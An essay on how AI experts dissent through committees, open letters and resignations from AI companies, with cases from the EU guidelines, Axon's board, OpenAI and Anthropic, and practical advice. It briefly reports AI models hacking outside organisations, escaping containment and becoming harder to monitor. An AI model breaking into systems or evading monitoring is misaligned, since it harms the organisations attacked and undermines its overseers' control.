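Dissenting from inside a committee has an advantage over declining to sign at the end, because a member can object while the text is still changing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the 52-member group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. He helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and government systems that score citizens.

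Industry members resisted. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* quotes another member, Pachl, as saying that the head of a technology lobby group made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. The lobbyist declined to comment. A section on long-term risks, which warned about AI systems becoming extremely intelligent, was also removed. In March 2019, Metzinger (2019) presented slides at the European Parliament reporting that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

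The group published its guidelines in April with a note that members supported the overall framework but did not necessarily agree with every statement. Such a disclaimer protects members without telling anyone who objected to what. Metzinger was more specific in a newspaper article, which circulated in English as *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He accused the group of ethical white-washing and argued that universities and civil society should take the debate back from industry. Yet he also called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" and the best in the world on its subject (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Expert commentary*). The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped him write material that the group left out, publicly shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019).

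This was honest dissent, because Metzinger gave the guidelines credit and told readers what industry had removed. But a Commission official could quote "the best in the world" and leave out the rest, and many people who used the guidelines would never see his newspaper article. A signed minority statement attached to the guidelines, listing the deleted red lines, would have been harder to miss.

The guidelines did not change, but part of the idea later became law. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring and several other practices. The Act exempts military uses, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. Members of the European Parliament and many campaign groups also pushed for prohibitions, so Metzinger's influence is hard to estimate. Staying did not give the ethicists reliable influence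 either. In 2020 two of them complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission's next policy paper showed it had failed to listen to its own experts.

### New York's algorithm task force

New York City set up a task force in 2018 to study the automated systems its agencies used, for example to assign children to schools. The law that created it was already a half-measure, because its sponsor had first proposed that agencies publish their systems' source code and the city council settled for a committee that would make recommendations.

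Members could not study the systems because officials would not give them a full list. In April 2019 two of them, the computer scientists Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the council in written testimony that this lack of information threatened the whole exercise. Both kept their seats, and the official report, published that November, contained mostly general principles.

A few weeks later, the AI Now Institute published *Confronting Black Boxes*, which it called a shadow report. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute, had served on the task force. Rashida Richardson edited the report, with contributions from advocates and researchers outside the task force. *Confronting Black Boxes* described how the process had failed and made much more specific recommendations, so other cities could copy its proposals or at least avoid New York's mistakes.

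In 2019 the mayor created a post to oversee the city's algorithms, and in 2022 his successor merged it into a larger technology office. A law passed that year requires agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use, which is roughly the information members had wanted four years earlier. The dissent probably helped sustain demand for that information, though the council had its own reasons to want a list.

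The members may have made their main mistake at the start, when they accepted their seats without first insisting on a right to see the list. If they had insisted, the city would have had to agree or explain its refusal in 2018. Instead, they lent the task force their names for about a year before the public learned that it lacked basic facts. A shadow report can also arrive too late. By December 2019, most reporters had stopped covering the subject.

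### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that helped design responsible scaling policies, took part in a review of Anthropic in 2026 and publicly disagreed with the company. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up.

METR also estimated from internal company data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, in a filing for investors, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. Its conclusion was therefore close to METR's, but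 it did not accept METR's evidence. The review may have influenced the decision, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things.

METR could do more than Apollo because it had enough evidence to reach a view, but it had difficulty showing that evidence to anyone else. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but it leaves readers to choose between METR's word and the company's. Before starting, a reviewer could ask the company to justify each redaction in a sentence and to let an independent person, such as a government evaluator, see the full version.

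A company that publishes a critical review every few months may also come to treat dissent as routine, a danger the war advisers of the 1960s discovered. Reviewers can make this harder by saying in each review which of their earlier criticisms the company has dealt with.

### The Axon ethics board

Leaving a board is a stronger protest than dissenting on it, and most people can do it only once. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside AI ethics board in 2018. The next year, the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed not to.

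In 2021 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones carrying Tasers. After about a year of discussion, the board voted eight to four against the trial. A few weeks later, in May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools and a network of surveillance cameras. The plan went far beyond the trial the board had rejected, and the board published its objections the same day.

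Nine members, a clear majority, then resigned together. Smith paused the project on 5 June, the day before they released their statement, and mentioned the departures in his announcement. The threat of a joint resignation therefore seems to have contributed to the pause, although teachers, parents and reporters were also attacking the plan.

Axon set up a new advisory council and remained interested in drones, buying a company in 2023 that makes small ones for indoor police operations. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led the old board, criticised the trial. Axon might have gone ahead even if he and the others had stayed, since it had already ignored one of their votes, but they were no longer there to review the cameras before the trial.

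The resignations stopped one product, at least temporarily, but constrained the company much less in later years. Google's staff had the same experience with military work. People who withdraw should decide beforehand who will monitor the organisation after they leave. They could also state the terms on which they or others would return, such as a requirement that the company publish its reasons whenever it overrides the board. Without such terms, the company can recruit a friendlier board and has no obligations to the old one.

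### Reporters Without Borders and the EU code

Withdrawal is much weaker when only one of many participants leaves. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of them, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, left in 2025 after several drafts. It objected that the drafts did not protect people's access to reliable news, and it wanted AI companies to treat threats to that access as a serious risk of their models.

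The drafters continued without the group. The final code, published in July 2025, requires the most advanced developers to assess four named dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation overlaps with the group's concern, but the code has no specific safeguard for journalism.

Leaving still had some value for Reporters Without Borders, because officials could no longer count it among the organisations that had helped shape the final text, and it could criticise the code freely. But its departure hardly affected the people writing the code, since hundreds of other groups remained and several wanted quite different things. An organisation in that position would do better to find ten allies first, or to stay until the last draft and publish its objections alongside the final version. It should leave sooner if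 the organisers are using its name to claim they have consulted journalists.

This case was about news, and the code is considerably stronger on catastrophic risk. A safety researcher who had left in sympathy would have given up a chance to influence the chapter that mattered most to them.

### The 400 scientists' demand

A researcher can combine any of these forms of refusal with a demand. The October 2026 letter on AI containment came close to doing so. Its more than 400 signatories rejected the way companies were testing dangerous models and said what should replace it, though they did not turn down a particular law or resign from anything. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported that their models had hacked outside organisations.

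According to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), the scientists' letter called for companies to use strong barriers in the short term for models capable of cyberattacks, including disconnecting them from the internet. In the longer term, the scientists wanted an international standards body. Nichols notes that companies would have to report every security incident in which a model escaped to this body. Creating it could take years, but journalists can ask companies now whether they test such models offline.

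Several signatories had official roles. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis co-lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield had just joined the prime minister's AI advisory council. They criticised current practice without giving up their access, probably because they were asking the government to do more rather than accusing it of bad faith.

It is too early to credit the letter with much. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international board with incident reporting before the scientists published their letter. In November Macron listed better sharing of alerts after serious incidents among the priorities of the Paris Call, which covers part of what the scientists wanted. Bengio had signed the letter, and LawZero then supported the Call. It was reasonable for him to publish a demand and then back an agreement that seems to meet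 some of it, as long as he keeps asking for the rest.

A demand can also be flawed because it is impossible to satisfy or check. "Take safety seriously" specifies no definite action, so a company can simply announce that it has complied. The MisAnthropic Statement has a related problem because it names no remedy.

### Practical steps

It usually makes sense to start with the mildest form of refusal that will make the point, because a researcher can escalate later but can seldom go back. Axon's board moved from a vote to a public objection and then to resignations within weeks. The exception is an irreversible decision, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), after which anyone can copy the model. A researcher who expects a milder protest to fail may not have time for a second protest before such a decision.

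**Agree conditions before joining.** An expert has the most bargaining power before the organisation announces their name. An email is enough, provided that somebody with authority replies to it. It should settle:

- what information the expert will see, and by when;
- which decisions the organisation must bring to the expert before it announces them;
- whether the expert may publish disagreements, and who decides what to redact;
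- how the organisation may describe the expert's role;
- whether the expert may explain their reasons if they leave.

If the organisation won't agree to the expert's conditions, the expert has learned something useful and loses little by declining. An organisation that agrees can still break its word, but the conditions make the breach easy to prove.

**Experts should put objections in writing.** A good objection takes a page, identifies the clause, describes the harm the expert expects and proposes a change. The expert sends it before the decision. Because Axon's members had held a vote, they could show at once that the company had gone against their advice. People may forget a complaint made only in meetings. If the material is confidential, the expert can ask the organisation to approve a short public summary when sending the objection, while everyone is still on good terms.

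**Acting jointly.** People often hold back because they fear being the only one to object, and a conditional pledge can help. Suppose each of a board's twelve members tells a trusted colleague how many others would have to resign before they would too. If seven of them say "at least five others", the colleague can tell those seven that they have enough, and they can resign on the same day. If only three say so, nothing happens and nobody is exposed. Joint statements tend to become vague as more people edit them, so it helps to settle the main demand before seeking signatures.

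A researcher who declines to sign should say what version they would sign. Someone asked to support a declaration like the Paris Call might write: "I can't sign this, because it lets each company decide how much risk to take. I would sign if the companies agreed to publish a common limit by June." The organisers then know what would have to change, and if the companies agree, anyone can check in June whether they kept their promise. The demand has to be sincere, so someone who would refuse anything short of a halt should say that. It also helps to write a private note beforehand saying whether a partial concession, such as each company publishing a separate limit, would be enough. Without one, the researcher may be tempted to accept because the organisers have tried hard, or to refuse because the argument has become heated.

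## Resigning from an AI company

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied 389 senior American officials who chose to leave the federal government between 1900 and 1970, excluding those who had probably left because of age or illness. Only 34 of them (8.7%) protested in public, and doing so seems to have greatly reduced their chances of returning to a senior federal post. According to a review in the Foreign Service Journal (1975), one of the 34 (about 3%) later got a federal post at least as senior as the one they had left, compared with 73 of the 355 who left quietly (about 21%).

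In Britain, 42 of 78 comparable officials protested when they left. They were slightly more likely to regain high office than those who left quietly (45% against 42%). Weisband and Franck think this is partly because British ministers who resign usually keep their seats in Parliament, where they can still speak publicly and work their way back into office.

Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, objected that such figures can't show why someone didn't return. A protester's party may have lost the next election, or the protester may no longer have wanted a government job. This objection is fair, but one in 34 is low enough for anyone in a similar position to take the risk seriously.

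Resigning in protest has since become more common in Washington. Clark's *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2021) counts more than a hundred officials who resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* lists about 70 more from his second. Both counts probably include people too junior to have been included in Weisband and Franck's study.

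AI researchers can find another job more easily than those officials, because several companies, non-profits and governments compete to hire them. But they more often stand to lose money by resigning, because AI companies pay them partly in shares.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly once its systems approached human-level intelligence. Jan Leike resigned a month later. He had co-led a team researching how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and OpenAI had promised that team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

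At the time, OpenAI asked people who left to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Within a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take back their equity and released most of them from the agreement.

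This is probably the clearest change in company rules that has followed an AI resignation. Reporters had the documents, so OpenAI could hardly dispute the facts. The fix was also cheap, and a company that competes for researchers doesn't want to be known for threatening the ones who leave. Leike's complaint about computing power would have cost far more to satisfy. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee eleven days after his complaint, but Altman sat on the committee until September.

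On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. They asked AI companies for four promises.

| What the letter asked for | What had changed by late 2026 |
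|---|---|
| No agreements that stop staff criticising a company over risks, and no loss of vested equity for criticism | OpenAI dropped both terms shortly before the letter |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body | California's SB 53 makes large developers give some staff an anonymous internal channel |
| A culture that allows open criticism, provided staff protect trade secrets | Nothing that outsiders can easily check |
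| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information after other channels have failed | SB 53 protects reports to officials, but not to the press |

SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. A researcher who spends their time training models may well not be covered. The EU's general whistleblower law, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further than SB 53 by protecting some public disclosures, for example when officials have failed to act on a report.

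It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to these laws. One signatory, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He and Kokotajlo publicly supported SB 1047, which would also have protected whistleblowers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that the world was "in peril", partly because of AI, and said his team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. His warning did not specify what Anthropic should do differently. *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns* adds that he planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on the day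 it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in a newspaper essay.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more notice. He had spent about three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) stresses that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, rather than fake. He also said that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but believed they had to get there first.

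According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His statement was therefore a forecast by someone who knew the technology well rather than a report of specific wrongdoing, and outsiders can't check it as they could check OpenAI's exit agreements.

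Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no reason to talk up their value. He did still own a stake in OpenAI. Warnings of extinction could raise the value of that stake if they work as advertising, as some critics of the industry believe, or lower it if they frighten investors.

Two senior colleagues agreed with him in public without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that staff really believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)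 quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and many researchers would give a much lower one, but it isn't an outlier. Nolan notes that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the risk of extinction or something as severe at 5%, or at 10% when asked about losing control of AI.

Coxon and Hubinger therefore agreed about the danger, and roughly about the state of the science, but they disagreed about whether the risk that a less careful company would win was a good enough reason to stay.

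### Joe Benton and David Robinson

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about ten days before Coxon resigned. He had meant to explain his departure later, but Coxon's post prompted him to publish an essay on 11 September. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that governments won't restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. A company could lose control of its systems, or set off a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, without the public finding out. Benton hoped METR could show that independent checks are possible.

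Benton also said what he wanted from the companies:

- more disclosure about how fast their models are improving, and how close those models are to improving themselves;
- stricter reporting of safety incidents and near misses;
- safety frameworks that meet a minimum standard, with independent assessors to verify it.

He thought that even holding progress at its present pace would help. He noted that companies that agreed to slow down could face antitrust lawsuits, and that a law could fix this problem.

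David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years there and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), led the safety reports for twelve product launches. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

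OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

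OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson's objection, which was to strengthening practices only after each failure. A better reply would have been that small failures teach a company how to avoid large ones. Robinson's case is strongest where a single failure could be irreversible, because the lesson would come too late. His comparison would also be more useful if it included a limit on acceptable risk, like the one Siméon Campos had wanted in RSPs.

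### Bengio's call to leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", telling those who truly put safety first that "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies". He began by admitting that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he loved his research and needed to believe it was harmless. He suspected that others were now reasoning the same way.

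Bengio said he was not judging people who stay. He conceded that they have real reasons to, above all "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". But he thought that safety work inside the companies was failing to slow the race, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that a particular country or company has to build such systems first, because he thought none of them was prepared to do so safely.

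He was also recruiting, as well as advising, for LawZero, the non-profit he founded, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He was open about this, and wrote that LawZero lacked time and people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That is considerable for a non-profit but small compared with what the largest developers spend, so a researcher whose work needs the most advanced models might get less done there.

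The letter is in some tension with *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which he had given in September. In the speech, he said that the race "is not a law of nature" but a product of choices the companies make. If so, somebody inside a company might influence those choices, which is a reason to stay. Bengio's answer was probably in the same speech, where he said that the companies could slow down but that nobody should count on it. He wanted governments to license frontier AI and make developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Yet he told the researchers that he didn't expect sufficient regulation in time. Someone who agrees with him on both points has to believe that outside technical work can succeed without restraint from the companies or help from the law.

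### The case for staying

Hubinger had in effect answered a month earlier, when he agreed with Coxon and stayed at Anthropic. The fullest argument for staying is based on access, safer models and who would take the job next.

Safety staff see new systems before anyone else does. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026, argues that people inside notice risks first and then rely on outside experts to help deal with them. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and had helped look into why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. An outside evaluator would find either job much harder without somebody inside the company who wanted it to succeed.

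But their dismissal also shows how easily researchers can lose that access. They denied leaking to the press, and said that conduct that was normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next. They feared that colleagues would now be afraid to talk to outsiders. If they are right, staying at OpenAI has become less valuable, because a safety researcher who can't consult anyone outside loses much of the benefit of access.

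People who stay can also make models safer directly. Anthropic's own staff built the filters against biological weapons that it turned on in 2025, and no outside campaigner could have built them. Bengio objects that such work helps companies ship the next model. The same project can do both, so it helps to ask what the company would do if the work failed. Success speeds up the release if the company would otherwise have delayed it, and makes the model a little less dangerous if the company would have released it anyway.

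Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, faced the same argument when he was told that a keener chemist would take the weapons research job if he refused it. The problem also arose in government during the Watergate scandal in 1973, when the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left rather than dismiss the special prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. Robert Bork, the third-ranking official, carried out the order and stayed. Shapiro defends him because he kept the prosecutor's staff at work and appointed a successor who continued the investigation. The two men who left helped to create the public outcry that made a successor necessary, so the investigation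 seems to have continued because they left and Bork stayed.

The effect of a safety researcher's resignation depends partly on who would replace her. Suppose she finds ten serious flaws a year. If her likely replacement would find eight, the company's safety team would find two fewer flaws a year after she left. If the replacement would find only two, it would find eight fewer. Suppose also that at an outside evaluator she would find three flaws a year that the company would otherwise miss or keep quiet about. She should then leave if her replacement would find eight flaws, but stay if the replacement would find only two. So when a researcher says that her work is vital and that the company could easily replace her, the first claim is a reason to stay and the second is a reason to leave.

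The argument works differently for people who make models more capable, as Coxon did. Their leaving slows the company down if it can't replace them with someone just as good, and changes little if it can. Either way, the company doesn't lose a safeguard. Bengio's call is therefore more persuasive for them than for the safety researchers who are most likely to listen to it.

According to Clark, the legal scholar David Luban argues that officials who stay in order to soften bad policies need room to manoeuvre, meaning a workplace that tolerates some protest and pushback. A researcher can check whether she has it by looking for decisions that she or her team changed in the past year. If she can't name one, she may only feel influential, as officials caught in the effectiveness trap did during the Vietnam War.

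*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They had known that AI was dangerous when they joined, but they later lost trust in the people running the companies. Staff described leaders who listened carefully, promised change and then did nothing. Because all eight interviewees had left, their accounts are bound to be gloomier than those of people who stayed.

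### What the resignations changed

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. It is unclear how much of that attention he caused. Only days before, OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had said that AI was entering a frightening phase. The summer's break-ins by AI models had already alarmed people, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks credit part of the later surge to chief executives who called for a slowdown.

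Sharma gave a similar warning in February, before most of this had happened, and it led to nothing comparable. That suggests the summer's incidents had made people more receptive. Coxon also spoke more plainly, and Hubinger and Marks backed him up within a day. The Next Web thought Hubinger's reply was the more newsworthy of the two, because he was the person Anthropic paid to work on the problem. Hourly data on searches and news stories could help separate these causes, since Coxon, his colleagues and the chief executives spoke at different times. The data would not show whether anyone had changed their mind.

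The effect of Coxon's resignation on company policy in 2026 is even harder to find. The break-ins had led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some tests and training before he resigned. On the day he announced his departure, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran headlines about AI companies discussing whether to audit one another (29 September) and six companies signing the White House accord (13 October). Crediting Coxon with the audit discussions or the accord would require explaining why the break-ins were not enough to cause them.

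Bernie Sanders said the day after Coxon's posts that he agreed with them and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He unveiled one that month. But he had already called for AI regulation, and drafting a bill that creates a government department usually takes longer than a few weeks, so Coxon may have given him a better moment to announce it. The whistleblower clauses of SB 53 are a likelier example of resignations affecting the law, because they deal with the problem that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had described. However, they came more than a year later and gave only part of what the letter had asked for.

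A resignation may bring gains, but the company can also lose safety work. Anthropic lost none directly when Coxon left, since he worked on capabilities. OpenAI lost a team leader when Leike left, but he joined Anthropic the same month, so the field kept his skills. Benton's work moved from a company to an evaluator. OpenAI lost more in the autumn of 2026, when Robinson and the three dismissed researchers left within a short time. Outsiders could roughly measure such losses by checking how long the posts stay empty and whether the next safety reports are shorter or arrive later.

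If Anthropic's most worried safety researchers all took Bengio's advice, the company would lose many of the people who might object to a dangerous release. It would also find it harder to tell investors and officials that the most worried people in the field work there. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

### Choices before resigning

A threat to resign can achieve more than a resignation if the employer needs the person. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration planned lie detector tests for officials with access to secrets. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, told reporters that he would leave if the government said it didn't trust him, and the White House soon backed down. Few researchers matter that much to their employer on their own, and Clark finds that concerted action is most powerful when a group of senior officials threatens to resign together. In January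 2021, leaders of the Justice Department told President Trump that they would resign if he replaced the acting attorney general with an official who backed his claims of election fraud, and he dropped the idea.

The timing of a resignation affects how people hear the reason for it. In June 2016, before Trump's first election, the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes argued that resigning over a particular illegal order is far more powerful than resigning before anything has happened. Coxon resigned before anything had happened and reached a huge audience, but he had no particular decision for Anthropic to reverse. Waiting for such a decision is also risky, because it might be irreversible. A researcher can handle this by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as a release before the company has finished its own loss-of-control tests, and giving the list to a friend who will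 hold her to it.

A researcher who is considering resigning should see an employment lawyer before she tells anyone at work, preferably one her employer doesn't pay. The lawyer can tell her what she has already signed, when her shares vest, whether an exit agreement would restrict her and whether SB 53 covers her job. If she is in the United States on a common type of work visa, she may have only 60 days after her job ends to find another employer. Anthropic staff gained one protection when their company went public in November 2026, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that the company has misled investors, which could include misleading them about safety.

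Giving up shares isn't a duty. Coxon's sacrifice made him easier to believe, but a person with children and no savings can reasonably wait two months. Anyone who keeps shares in an AI company should say so when criticising it or its competitors.

Evidence is usually the hardest thing for a leaver to provide. Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", and a member of Congress who read them would have had little to investigate. But copying internal documents can bring dismissal or a lawsuit, and may endanger people if the documents describe how to misuse a model. Much of what a leaver needs is already public. She can compare a company's published promises with its published system cards. Richard Garwin also drew on public sources when he testified against the supersonic airliner. She can report the rest to the state attorney general or another authority the law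 allows, and tell the public only that she has done so.

The demand comes next. Benton's list is good, but a departing researcher who knows one area well can be more exact. She might write: "The company should publish the results of its loss-of-control tests before it releases each model, and let an outside evaluator see them in full. It could start with the model due in March." Journalists can then ask in March whether the company has done this.

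One of the people New York Magazine interviewed planned to decide not to take part, resign, probably tell everyone, and then had no idea what would come next. That last step deserves some thought before resigning. An evaluator such as METR offers continued contact with the companies, on terms the companies largely set. A government institute may have legal powers but pays less. A rival AI company pays well but may have the same problem. Kokotajlo went on to lead a small forecasting group, which in 2025 published a scenario of how AI might escape human control that Vice-President Vance said he had read. British ministers who resign can go back to Parliament, but a researcher has to arrange an equivalent position for herself, ideally with an employer who has agreed in writing that she may keep criticising the old one.
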